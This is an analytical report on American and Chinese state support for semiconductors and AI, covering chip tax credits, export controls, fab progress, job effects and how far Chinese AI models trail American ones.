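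Supporters of a ban argued that it would slow Chinese AI, while supporters of sales argued that the revenue would pay for American research and that Chinese developers would keep using American technology. Both strategies take years to work, but the government held each for only a few months. Nvidia could not plan production for a market that government announcements opened and closed. Chinese buyers learned that Washington might cut off their supply at any time, which Beijing already cites as a reason to buy from Huawei.

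Congress may take some control over chip exports away from the president. Many Republicans have joined Democrats in promising to pursue tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, which describes growing hostility to Nvidia in both parties. Rules written into law would probably be stricter than the president's and would be harder to reverse.

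### What ends in 2026

Congress provided CHIPS Act money for factories only through September 2026, but companies with contracts can collect payments into the 2030s. The end of the appropriations therefore won't interrupt projects already under way. The Commerce Department had about $3.8 billion left to award in mid-July.

The credit's deadline matters more. A company that begins construction after 31 December 2026 cannot claim the credit. Congress raised the rate in the 2025 tax law but did not change the deadline.

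Several bills would extend the credit. One in the House, which the trade association SEMI (2025) welcomed in November 2025, would continue it through 2031 and cover materials suppliers. On 19 November 2026 Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a simpler bill, S. 5809, to extend the credit by five years. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee. In the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, its Republican chair, Mike Crapo, and senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, had already promised to work for an extension.

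All four senators come from states with a large stake in chips. Micron is based in Crapo's Idaho, Intel does much of its research and manufacturing in Wyden's Oregon, Samsung is building in Texas and TSMC in Arizona. Support in both parties is therefore likely to last, largely regardless of whether the credit is worth its cost. Similar local interests lead Chinese cities to protect their own chipmakers.

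Congress had not extended the credit by late November, Park reports. On 3 December Trump signed a large bipartisan law on faster permits, announced in the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law may help fabs that need power lines, but it was unlikely to include the credit. The bill had no tax section when senators introduced it in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It became law in about nine weeks, so Congress can move quickly when enough members want to. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any extension bill that has not passed by then.

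The industry has lobbied hard for the credit. Circuits Assembly's *SEMI Applauds Statement from Senators Crapo and Wyden* (2026) quotes SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, as saying that the approaching deadline was adding uncertainty for members planning to expand. SEMI (2026) warned that a lapse would threaten billions of dollars of planned investment. SEMI's members collect the credit, so these warnings should be discounted somewhat. Michel, by contrast, wants Congress to let the credit expire on schedule.

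Some of the investment is probably arriving early. In early December, less than four weeks before the deadline, Trump joined TSMC to break ground on the expansion of its Arizona site, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). TSMC has plenty of customers waiting and might have started then anyway, but every company with a site ready has a strong reason to begin work before the end of the year.

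### What a deadline does to a company's plans

A company that is certain to build a $10 billion fab, all of which qualifies for the credit, would earn $3.5 billion if it began by 31 December. If it waited a year, it would earn the same amount only if Congress renewed the credit at the same rate. At a 60% chance of renewal, the expected credit is $2.1 billion (0.6 × $3.5 billion), so waiting would cost the company $1.4 billion on average.

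Waiting a year would also help the company, because it would know more about which chips its customers want and could choose its machines accordingly. Suppose this benefit is worth $1 billion.

| Chance of renewal | Expected credit after waiting | Expected loss of credit | Net result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.5 billion | None | Gain of $1.0 billion |
| 90% | $3.15 billion | $0.35 billion | Gain of $0.65 billion |
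| 60% | $2.1 billion | $1.4 billion | Loss of $0.4 billion |
| 30% | $1.05 billion | $2.45 billion | Loss of $1.45 billion |

The company should wait if it thinks the chance of renewal is above about 71%, and otherwise start at once. Uncertainty about the credit leads the company to build this fab earlier, when it knows less about its market, rather than cancel it. It may need to spend only 5% of the cost, or $500 million, to qualify, because that counts as a start if the work then continues.

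Uncertainty about renewal harms companies that cannot start building before the credit expires. Suppose a company has no site yet and could not begin before 2028. Its fab would lose $2.5 billion over its life without the credit and make $1 billion with it, not counting the $200 million the company must first spend on land, permits and design. If the credit were certain, preparing would be worth $800 million. At a 60% chance of renewal, it is worth $400 million (0.6 × $1 billion − $200 million), since the company would drop the project if Congress let the credit lapse. Preparing is still worthwhile in this case, but if the early costs were $700 million, the company would go ahead only if the credit were certain.

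Congress could soften the effect of a lapse by renewing the credit retroactively, as it has done with other expired tax breaks. But a company cannot borrow against that possibility, because a lender will look at the law as it stands.

Gelsinger concludes that a long commitment attracts more new investment than a high rate for a short time, and he wants the credit to run until 2032. The arithmetic supports him for companies still planning a fab. On a $10 billion fab, a guaranteed credit at the old 25% rate is worth $2.5 billion, while a 35% credit with a 60% chance of surviving has an expected value of $2.1 billion.

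## What has the money achieved in chips?

China has the most capacity for mature chips of any country and has become a serious producer of memory, but its best logic chips are still several years behind TSMC's. The United States is making leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale again, in Arizona, while several other subsidised fabs are years behind schedule. Public money explains only part of either country's results. American export controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they might not have won otherwise, and demand for AI processors gave companies a reason to expand even without grants.

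### Where China is strong and where it is weak

Kennedy reprints the Semiconductor Industry Association's estimates of each country's share of the value in each part of the industry in 2024.

| Part of the industry | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and testing | 28% | 2% |
| Wafer fabrication | 27% | 10% |
| Materials | 20% | 8% |
| Analogue, power and sensor chips | 14% | 38% |
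| Memory chips | 6% | 22% |
| Logic chips | 6% | 73% |
| Chipmaking equipment | 5% | 41% |
| Design software and reusable circuitry | 2% | 66% |

China does best where a company can borrow money, buy machines and add capacity, and worst where companies depend on know-how that their rivals have built up over decades. That fits DiPippo and colleagues' finding that Chinese credit works best for expanding and modernising factories.

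Mature chips are China's clearest success. In *A New Economic Security Consensus*, an analysis for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, Duchâtel and Sel (2026) expect China to have 39% of world capacity for chips above 22 nanometres by 2027. Much of the new capacity is for power and analogue chips, which European and Japanese companies have long dominated. In silicon carbide, a material for high-voltage chips in electric cars, China had 30% of world capacity by September 2025, and prices collapsed. Duchâtel and Sel blame Chinese competition for the bankruptcy of Wolfspeed, an American producer that had preliminary terms for a $750 million CHIPS grant. Wolfspeed's heavy debts also played a part.

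SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Its quarterly revenue reached $3 billion for the first time, up 36% from a year earlier, and its profit nearly tripled to $479 million. Kennedy warns that China could create a glut in mature chips, as it did in solar panels. That could still happen when demand weakens, because the fabs that Chinese cities have paid for will still be there.

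SMIC's growth has not brought it closer to TSMC in sales. SMIC had 6% of world foundry revenue at the start of 2024 and 5% to 6% in mid-2025, while TSMC's share rose from 63% to 71%. SMIC sold more chips, but the market for AI processors grew faster, and TSMC makes most of those.

### Seven nanometres without the best machines

ASML cannot sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China, so SMIC makes its most advanced chips with an older type, whose longer-wavelength light cannot print the finest lines in one pass. SMIC therefore splits the pattern for a layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another, each fitted into the gaps left by the last. Every extra pass takes time on an expensive machine, and a misalignment of a few nanometres between passes can ruin the chip.

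SMIC has taken this method further than many engineers expected. Its newest process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that entered mass production in 2020, according to an analysis of the chips reported in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). SMIC's wires are even closer together than those in Intel's newest process, 18A. But Intel fits in far more transistors, partly because it has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, so the wires on the front don't need to be as close together. SMIC's chips also fall short of modern processes in speed and energy use, which matter most to data-centre owners.

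Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is probably a bigger handicap than density. Kennedy puts SMIC's yield on advanced chips at a reported 20% to 40%, compared with 90% at TSMC. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 AI processors, the processing cost per working processor is about $420 to $830 at SMIC's yield and $185 at TSMC's.

| Yield | Working processors per wafer | Cost of each | Wafers needed for 100,000 processors |
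|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | $185 | About 1,900 |
| 30% | 18 | $556 | About 5,600 |

A determined state will find it easier to pay three times as much for each chip than to obtain three times as many wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 Chinese chip companies competing for the same limited production lines and calls this a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. Huawei, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and the start-ups Cambricon and Moore Threads all need a domestic fab because they cannot use TSMC, so giving one of them more money mostly helps it take wafers from the others.

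These yield figures are outsiders' estimates for chips older than N+3, so SMIC's yields may have improved. Kennedy still judges that SMIC is at least two to three generations behind TSMC and cannot get below 7 nanometres without ASML's machines. He thinks the gap may widen because TSMC is still advancing. TSMC plans to start volume production in 2028 on a process called A14, several generations beyond N6.

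### Memory

Three memory companies started in China in 2016, each backed by a provincial or city government. In 2018 the United States cut one of them, Fujian Jinhua, off from American equipment, and it never became a major producer. The other two are now among China's most successful chipmakers.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that phones and servers use to keep files when the power is off. Flash makers increase capacity by stacking layers of memory cells, and YMTC has reached more than 232 active layers, which brings it closer to Samsung and SK Hynix. It also did early work on hybrid bonding, which joins two finished wafers directly so that one can hold the memory and the other the circuits that control it.

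CXMT, a DRAM maker in Hefei, had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. SMIC's revenue in the same quarter was $3.19 billion.

CXMT's chief executive attributed the increase to more capacity, a faster ramp-up of its three fabs, and higher prices in a worldwide DRAM shortage. The shortage must account for a large part of it. Even if CXMT had doubled its output in a year, which would be very fast, its average price would have had to rise about 3.6 times to produce that revenue. The price boom is not an achievement of industrial policy, and it will end. But CXMT could profit from it only because Hefei and the state funds had paid for its fabs through years of losses. Irwin and Klenow's learning curve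 for DRAM suggests that a newcomer needs this kind of backer.

High-bandwidth memory is harder to make. The manufacturer has to thin the DRAM chips, stack them and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and one bad connection can spoil the whole stack. If each of eight layers goes on correctly 99% of the time, 92% of stacks work (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), but at 95% per layer only 66% do. YMTC's experience with bonding wafers may help with stacking. CXMT made its 2026 profits mainly in a seller's market for DRAM as a whole, so they do not prove that it has mastered the process. American rules have barred most sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, so a memory shortage can limit production of Chinese AI processors even when SMIC has the capacity to make more of them.

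### Equipment

Chinese companies account for only about 5% of the value in chipmaking equipment. Duchâtel and Sel find that they still struggle to supply reliable tools, and that Chinese fabs have turned to a booming second-hand market in which ASML and others profit. The government sensibly exempts essential machines, parts and materials from import duty if no Chinese company can yet make them, so the exemptions show where the policy has yet to succeed.

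China is progressing faster in the tools that deposit and etch films than in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that generates extreme ultraviolet light. The machine had not made a working chip, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from a prototype to machines that a fab could run all day, and it relied on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss that nobody else can make.

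### Made in China 2025 and the "disruptive failure"

Made in China 2025 called for China to make 40% of its core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Analysts usually apply the 70% target to chips, and China missed it by a wide margin. Chinese companies had 4.5% of world chip sales, according to the industry figures that Kennedy uses, and China buys about 30% of the world's chips. Even if those companies had exported nothing, they could have met only about 15% of Chinese demand (4.5 ÷ 30). Their share of Chinese demand is higher now because of CXMT, and it is higher in units than in value because Chinese companies sell cheaper chips. Counting foreign-owned fabs in China would raise the share further, but those fabs do little for self-reliance.

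Kennedy sorts Chinese industries by whether they have caught up with the world's leaders and whether their rise has disrupted the industry elsewhere. He calls advanced chips a "disruptive failure", meaning that China has not caught up but has still disrupted the industry elsewhere. He counts pharmaceuticals as a success that fits into the existing world industry, electric cars as a success that has disrupted it, and commercial aircraft as a failure that has caused little disruption, because Chinese airlines still buy from Boeing and Airbus.

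By "failure" Kennedy means that China still trails the leaders, and he grants that it has improved a great deal in absolute terms. American chip companies spend 17.7% of their sales on research, while Chinese ones spend 9.2% of much smaller sales, so he expects China to stay a "fast-follower", a phrase he takes from the analyst Jimmy Goodrich. The disruption comes partly from China's spending, which helped set off a race of subsidies and export restrictions that has rearranged supply chains around the world. It also comes from Chinese companies selling materials, mature chips and memory below their competitors' prices, which hurts foreign producers even though China has not reached the leading edge.

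He also explains why electric cars went so differently. A car company can improve gradually by making and selling millions of cars, and the established carmakers were slow to take up batteries. Only a few companies make leading-edge chips, all of them are determined to keep their lead, and governments block the sale of the best chipmaking machines. Those conditions will last, so more money alone is unlikely to close the gap.

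The label is fair for leading-edge logic but less so for the rest of the industry. Kennedy published in March 2026, before CXMT's record quarters. His test is also harsher than Beijing's. A Chinese official worried about an American embargo would rather have a 7-nanometre chip at three times the cost than no chip, and by that measure the spending achieved something valuable.

### Did subsidies make Chinese companies more productive?

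The International Monetary Fund economists who put the cost of Chinese industrial policy at about 4% of GDP a year also estimated that it lowered China's overall productivity by about 1.2% by steering capital and labour towards favoured industries. They used a model of the economy to compare actual production with what the same capital and labour could produce without that steering. At China's 2024 GDP of 135 trillion yuan, the loss is roughly 1.6 trillion yuan of output a year.

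If 100 yuan of machinery adds 12 yuan a year to output in a bakery but 8 yuan in a subsidised fab, each 100 yuan that a cheap loan moves from the bakery to the fab costs the country 4 yuan a year. The fab may still look profitable to its owner because the loan was cheap. The 1.2% estimate covers the whole economy, so it cannot show whether chips were a better or worse use of money than steel or solar panels. Models of this kind also tend to leave out spillovers, and they put no value on security. The 1.2% is therefore best read as what China gives up to get those benefits, whatever they are worth.

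Studies of individual companies are less favourable. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) compares the subsidies that listed Chinese companies received with estimates of each company's productivity before and after. More productive companies did not receive more money; if anything, it went to less productive ones, which then fell further behind. Subsidies labelled for research or new equipment did no better than the rest, though companies that received subsidies employed more people.

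*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) found little evidence of improvement in productivity, patents or profits among listed companies connected with that plan.

A struggling company may attract subsidies because it is struggling, so simply comparing subsidized companies with others can make the subsidies look less effective than they were. Following the same company over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because officials may step in just as a company starts to decline. The studies also end too early to show how chip subsidies turned out. CXMT would have looked like a poor investment for most of its life, and data ending in 2023 would have shown only its losses. But CXMT is one of many companies that received help, and a policy that succeeds through a few large winners still has to pay for the others, including failures such as Wuhan Hongxin.

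### How much did export controls do?

Between 2014 and 2018 China had the Big Fund but faced few American restrictions. Kennedy cites analyses from the 2010s that found that the country's efforts had achieved very little. He attributes the later progress directly to American pressure since 2018, which forced China to speed up and widen its work on self-reliance.

Sanctions helped Chinese toolmakers mainly through their customers. A fab manager will not risk a production line on an unproven Chinese machine when a proven American one is available. If the American supplier can no longer sell, the manager has to try the Chinese machine, report its faults and wait for a better version. For this reason, Duchâtel and Sel describe sanctions as a catalyst. Subsidies had paid Chinese toolmakers for years to build machines, but could not make fabs depend on them.

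Chip designers went through the same change. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese customers supplied 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SMIC shifted capacity towards them because their orders were growing faster than those of other customers. James calls this a captive market. Beijing closed it further in November 2025 by ordering state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

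Export controls explain only part of China's progress in chips. China has expanded just as strongly in mature chips, where the United States has left most trade unrestricted, and subsidies and a huge domestic market better explain that growth. In AI processors and many kinds of equipment, the controls pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers while the state funded the factories, and neither would have produced much progress alone. In the most advanced lithography, the controls cut off China's access to a machine, and Chinese spending has not yet produced a replacement.

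American export controls have slowed China at the leading edge but helped Chinese companies in almost every less advanced part of the industry. Some of the progress that Beijing credits to its planning, and that American lobbyists credit to Chinese subsidies, began as a response to the controls. No one can say how much, because no one knows how Chinese companies would have done with both the Big Fund's money and continued access to American tools.

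### The American fabs

The CHIPS Act's best result so far is TSMC's first fab in Phoenix. It has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. Those yields settle an old doubt about whether American workers could run a leading-edge foundry as well as Taiwanese workers. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, though one phone or tablet can contain several.

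Intel's new fab near Phoenix, Fab 52, started large-scale production in the last quarter of 2025. Other projects have slipped.

| Project | First planned start of production | Latest date | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | Started late 2024 | Shortage of skilled installers, which led TSMC to predict a delay to 2025 |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Uncertainty over the federal grant, among others |
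| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025, then 2026 | Slow federal funding, according to trade media |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
| Micron, first New York fab | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies; environmental review |
| Amkor packaging plant, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | New site and a larger project |

Most of these dates and reasons come from the Congressional Research Service. The delays had different causes, only some of which the US government could have prevented. TSMC and Samsung both postponed fabs while they waited for their awards, and the Commerce Department would probably have saved them months by moving faster.

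Labour was a separate problem. In July 2023, TSMC said it could not find enough people in Arizona who knew how to install equipment in an advanced fab. Local construction unions objected to its plan to bring workers from Taiwan. The two sides settled in December 2023, reportedly agreeing that TSMC would support training and could bring in some specialists. The first fab started in late 2024, within the schedule that TSMC (2022) had announced before the dispute.

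Micron still needed permits for its New York site despite its subsidies. The company has to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland there, so Congress's 2024 exemption from environmental review did not cover the project. Micron started work in January 2026 and then faced lawsuits and local demands for binding promises on pollution.

Demand from customers seems to have mattered more than any of this. The government offered TSMC, Intel and Samsung broadly the same terms, and TSMC, which had customers waiting, moved fastest. It had postponed its second fab to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American clients urged it to, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Intel won a larger grant than TSMC but delayed its Ohio fab by four years because it lacked orders to fill it, and was still building there in June 2026. Samsung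 also lacked orders for its Taylor fab until July 2025, when Tesla signed a contract worth $16.5 billion.

Fabs also take a long time to start production after the building is finished. TSMC completed the shell of its second fab in 2025, planned to start moving in equipment at the end of 2026, and will then need months to get the line producing usable chips. Customers also have to test their own designs on the line. TSMC expects its third fab to reach volume production by the end of the decade and has given no date for the fifth, where it broke ground on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick wants the United States to have 40% of leading-edge production by 2028, which looks very hard to reach on these schedules.

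Packaging remains the gap in the American chip supply chain. TSMC started early work on its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, and Amkor's will open in 2028. Until then, many AI processors made in Phoenix will have to be sent to Asia for packaging, so American fabs give only partial protection against a blockade of Taiwan.

### What happened to jobs

Employment is a poor measure of a policy meant to secure the supply of chips, but employment data are available early, and politicians promised jobs. *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) made the first national estimate of the law's effect on employment, using difference-in-differences. If employment grows by 12% in places the law affected and by 4% in similar places, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points.

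Everything depends on choosing similar places, so Erten and colleagues made two comparisons with county data through the end of 2024.

| Counties affected | Compared with | Extra chip jobs per county | Increase | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 with chip facilities of any kind | Counties with other high-tech industry but no chip facilities | 110 | 12.7% | About 16,000 |
| 83 with a fab | Counties with chip facilities but no fab | 180 | 11.8% | About 15,000 |

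The national totals are the jobs per county multiplied by the number of counties. The two comparisons agree closely despite using different comparison counties, which is reassuring. The totals are well below the 42,000 new industry jobs that the industry's trade association forecast in May 2021.

Affected counties also gained about 140 to 200 construction jobs each. In the final 2026 version of their study, Erten and colleagues estimate indirect gains in construction and among suppliers at 15,000 to 30,000 jobs nationwide, down from 28,000 to 35,000 in their December 2025 draft. The evidence on suppliers is mixed, and the size of the revision is a good reason to rely on the direct figure.

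The same study dated the extra hiring to June 2021, the month of the Senate's first vote and more than a year before the law passed. Erten and colleagues conclude that executives expected a law to pass and acted early. This is plausible, but there was also a severe global chip shortage in mid-2021, which gave fabs a strong reason to hire. Comparing chip counties with other high-tech counties cannot remove the shortage's effect, because it raised demand for chips and not for, say, aircraft instruments. Comparing fab counties with other chip counties removes some of it. The true effect of the law may therefore be smaller than the estimates suggest. It could also grow, since the data end before most of the factories open.

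*Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 working paper by Wu and Liu from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examines Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel are building. No other county closely resembles Maricopa, so Wu and Liu compared it with a weighted mixture of counties until the end of 2025. For each industry, they took the 40 counties closest to Maricopa in size, excluding its neighbours and other places with huge chip projects, and weighted them so that the mixture followed Maricopa's employment before 2021.

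Chip manufacturing employment did not measurably change. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people by early 2025, but Intel was cutting its workforce over the same period, and the two roughly cancelled out. Construction gained about 9,700 jobs and the supply chain gained about 7,100, more than 80% of which were in wholesale trade and technical services. Suppliers sent salespeople and engineers to Arizona but kept their factories where they were. Wu and Liu think suppliers will move production only once there are enough fabs nearby to justify the cost.

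By 2025 the Arizona total had reached about 26,500 jobs. Wu and Liu calculate that the federal grants cost about $550,000 per job, or close to $1 million with the tax credit. Earlier studies of government stimulus found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The $550,000 figure implies about $14.6 billion in grants, nearly the same as TSMC's and Intel's awards combined. Some of Intel's award was for Ohio, Oregon and New Mexico, so the cost per Arizona job may be somewhat lower.

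These jobs would be expensive even at half the price, and no grant design would have made them cheap, because a fab uses about six times as much capital per worker as the average factory. The cost per job should fall as more fabs open, since less than a quarter of the promised investment had taken place by the end of 2025. The construction jobs, however, will end when building stops. Consumer and housing prices in the county also rose by 4 to 5 percentage points more than in its artificial twin. Wu and Liu do not attribute all of this to the fabs, because the pandemic affected the same industries.

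### Would companies have built in America anyway?

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, more than two years before the CHIPS Act. Intel announced Fab 52 in March 2021, and Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, for a new fab that November. The federal government had not yet promised any of them money, but officials had been negotiating with chipmakers and a subsidy bill was before Congress for most of that time. The dates alone are therefore weak evidence on whether subsidies prompted the investments.

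TSMC's planned investment in Arizona rose from $40 billion in December 2022 to $165 billion by 2025 and $265 billion from July 2026, while its grant stayed at $6.6 billion. (President Trump said $365 billion at the December 2026 ground-breaking, but Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports that TSMC confirmed the total was still $265 billion.) This expansion is weaker evidence that grants did not matter than it first appears, because the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest increase to the January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan.

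But the chip investment credit grows with the investment. If all of the extra $100 billion qualified, TSMC would receive $35 billion from the Treasury, more than five times its grant. The real figure will be lower because not all of the investment will qualify, and fabs that TSMC starts after 2026 will get the credit only if Congress renews it. It would still be one of the largest subsidies any company has received for a single site. The trade deal and the tax credit both encouraged the investment, but the Commerce Department announced only the deal it had negotiated.

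Duchâtel and Sel think tariffs have been highly effective, arguing that the threatened chip tariff and its exemptions have turned investment into a "strategic license to operate". Under the January 2026 agreement, Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion of investment, and their tariff relief depends on how much capacity they build. Such commitments are hard to check, and companies had already planned some of the investment.

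Demand for AI explains why chipmakers are expanding, but it does not explain as well why they are expanding in the United States. Nvidia and Apple need more chips from TSMC, and TSMC could make them in Taiwan, where it builds faster and has its engineers and suppliers. Customers who fear a blockade of Taiwan have a reason to want some production in Arizona, and they can pay a little more for it. The tax credit and the tariff exemptions probably cover the rest of the extra cost.

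Without the CHIPS Act, the United States would probably still have had a TSMC fab in Arizona, and perhaps two, but not plans for a dozen chip and packaging plants by the 2030s. It is impossible to tell from TSMC's decisions how much of the difference is due to the subsidy and how much to the tariffs, because Congress raised the tax credit to 35% in July 2025 and Trump threatened a 100% chip tariff a month later.

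## How much does state support explain each country's position in AI?

American laboratories have the best AI models and most of the world's computing power, and private money funded nearly all of both. Chinese laboratories are a few months behind with a fraction of the computing power, and state investors bought into the best-known one only after it had succeeded. Public money matters much more for Chinese AI chips and for the electricity to run them.

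| Measure | Where the two countries stand in late 2026 | What public money contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | China about three months behind overall, six to seven in cybersecurity | Little in either country, apart from older research and education |
| Computing capacity | About 72% of what the world has added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% in China | Little in the United States, more in China |
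| Domestic AI chips | Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | A great deal in China |
| Use of AI | Surveys disagree about which country is ahead | Hard to detect so far |

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the company that made them. In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot.

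Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first day on which a closed model on public sale scored as high. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download.

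The 93-day gap depends partly on the date of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so its first paying customers were 52 days behind.

Other tests show a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared models' hacking and defensive skills in October 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An earlier study by Britain's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through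 most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week after Barry's estimate, so the gap in cybersecurity may have narrowed since.

The choice of test matters because developers can prepare for questions that anyone can read. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The three-month figure therefore probably understates how far Chinese models trail. It also leaves out anything the American laboratories have built but not released. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months.

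### Who paid for the laboratories?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek. The laboratory took no outside money until 2026, more than a year after its R1 model made it famous. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of the 50 billion yuan first round, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). A second round in October reportedly totaled about 105.5 billion yuan, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the largest investors' shares from company records.

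| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | State-backed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None reported | No |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | No |
| CATL, the battery maker | 5 | 10 | No |
| National AI fund | 1 | None reported | Yes |
| China Mobile | None reported | 8 | Yes |
| An entity of the broker Citic Securities | None reported | 8 | Yes |
| Monolith, a venture capital firm | None reported | 8 | No |
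| All others | 14 | 61 | Mixed |
| Total | 50 | 105.5 | |

The state-backed investors named in the table supplied about 17 billion of 155 billion yuan, or 11%. The true share is somewhat higher because the smaller investors include China Telecom and perhaps other state companies, although Citic Securities may have been investing partly for private clients. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

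State money made up 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and at least 15% of its second, but the timing matters more than these shares because both rounds closed after DeepSeek had shown that it could compete. The money raised in October may help to pay for models released in 2027, but it could not have paid for the ones that impressed people in 2025. China Mobile may also help DeepSeek as a customer and a supplier of computing, as it has helped other start-ups it invested in.

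Moonshot's early funding was also mostly private. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. The national AI fund joined a later round, after Moonshot had established itself, a pattern similar to DeepSeek's.

American AI laboratories depend on the state even less than Chinese ones do. Google funds its laboratory from its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors and their own sales. The federal government is one of their many customers. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Higher sales pay for more computing and better salaries, which lead to better models and more sales.

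American companies can also raise far more on the stock market than Chinese companies. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27% of Nvidia's value, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Chinese state funds are small compared with that gap in market value.

### The public research behind both

Governments paid for much of the science that AI companies depend on. The US Air Force supported early work at the University of Massachusetts on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward that laboratories now use to improve their models. Canadian public money helped sustain neural network research at the University of Toronto when few companies were interested. The National Science Foundation helped fund ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used in an image-recognition contest that a Toronto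 network won in 2012.

Chinese laboratories have drawn on the same research. Chan notes that they rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which reduce the computing needed for each answer by using only part of the model for any given piece of text. The idea goes back to a 1991 paper by researchers at MIT and Toronto. Because the researchers published their results, American and Canadian taxpayers helped both DeepSeek and OpenAI. Such spillovers justify public research, but research available to both countries cannot explain why one is ahead of the other.

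The largest public contribution to Chinese models has probably been the universities rather than the investment funds. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Most of them began at public universities, as Liang did at Zhejiang University, but many then left China. Wang writes that American laboratories attract Chinese researchers with higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues, so the Chinese state has paid to educate some of the people who keep the United States ahead.

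### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one, using the stronger model's answers to many thousands of questions. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of service forbid it.

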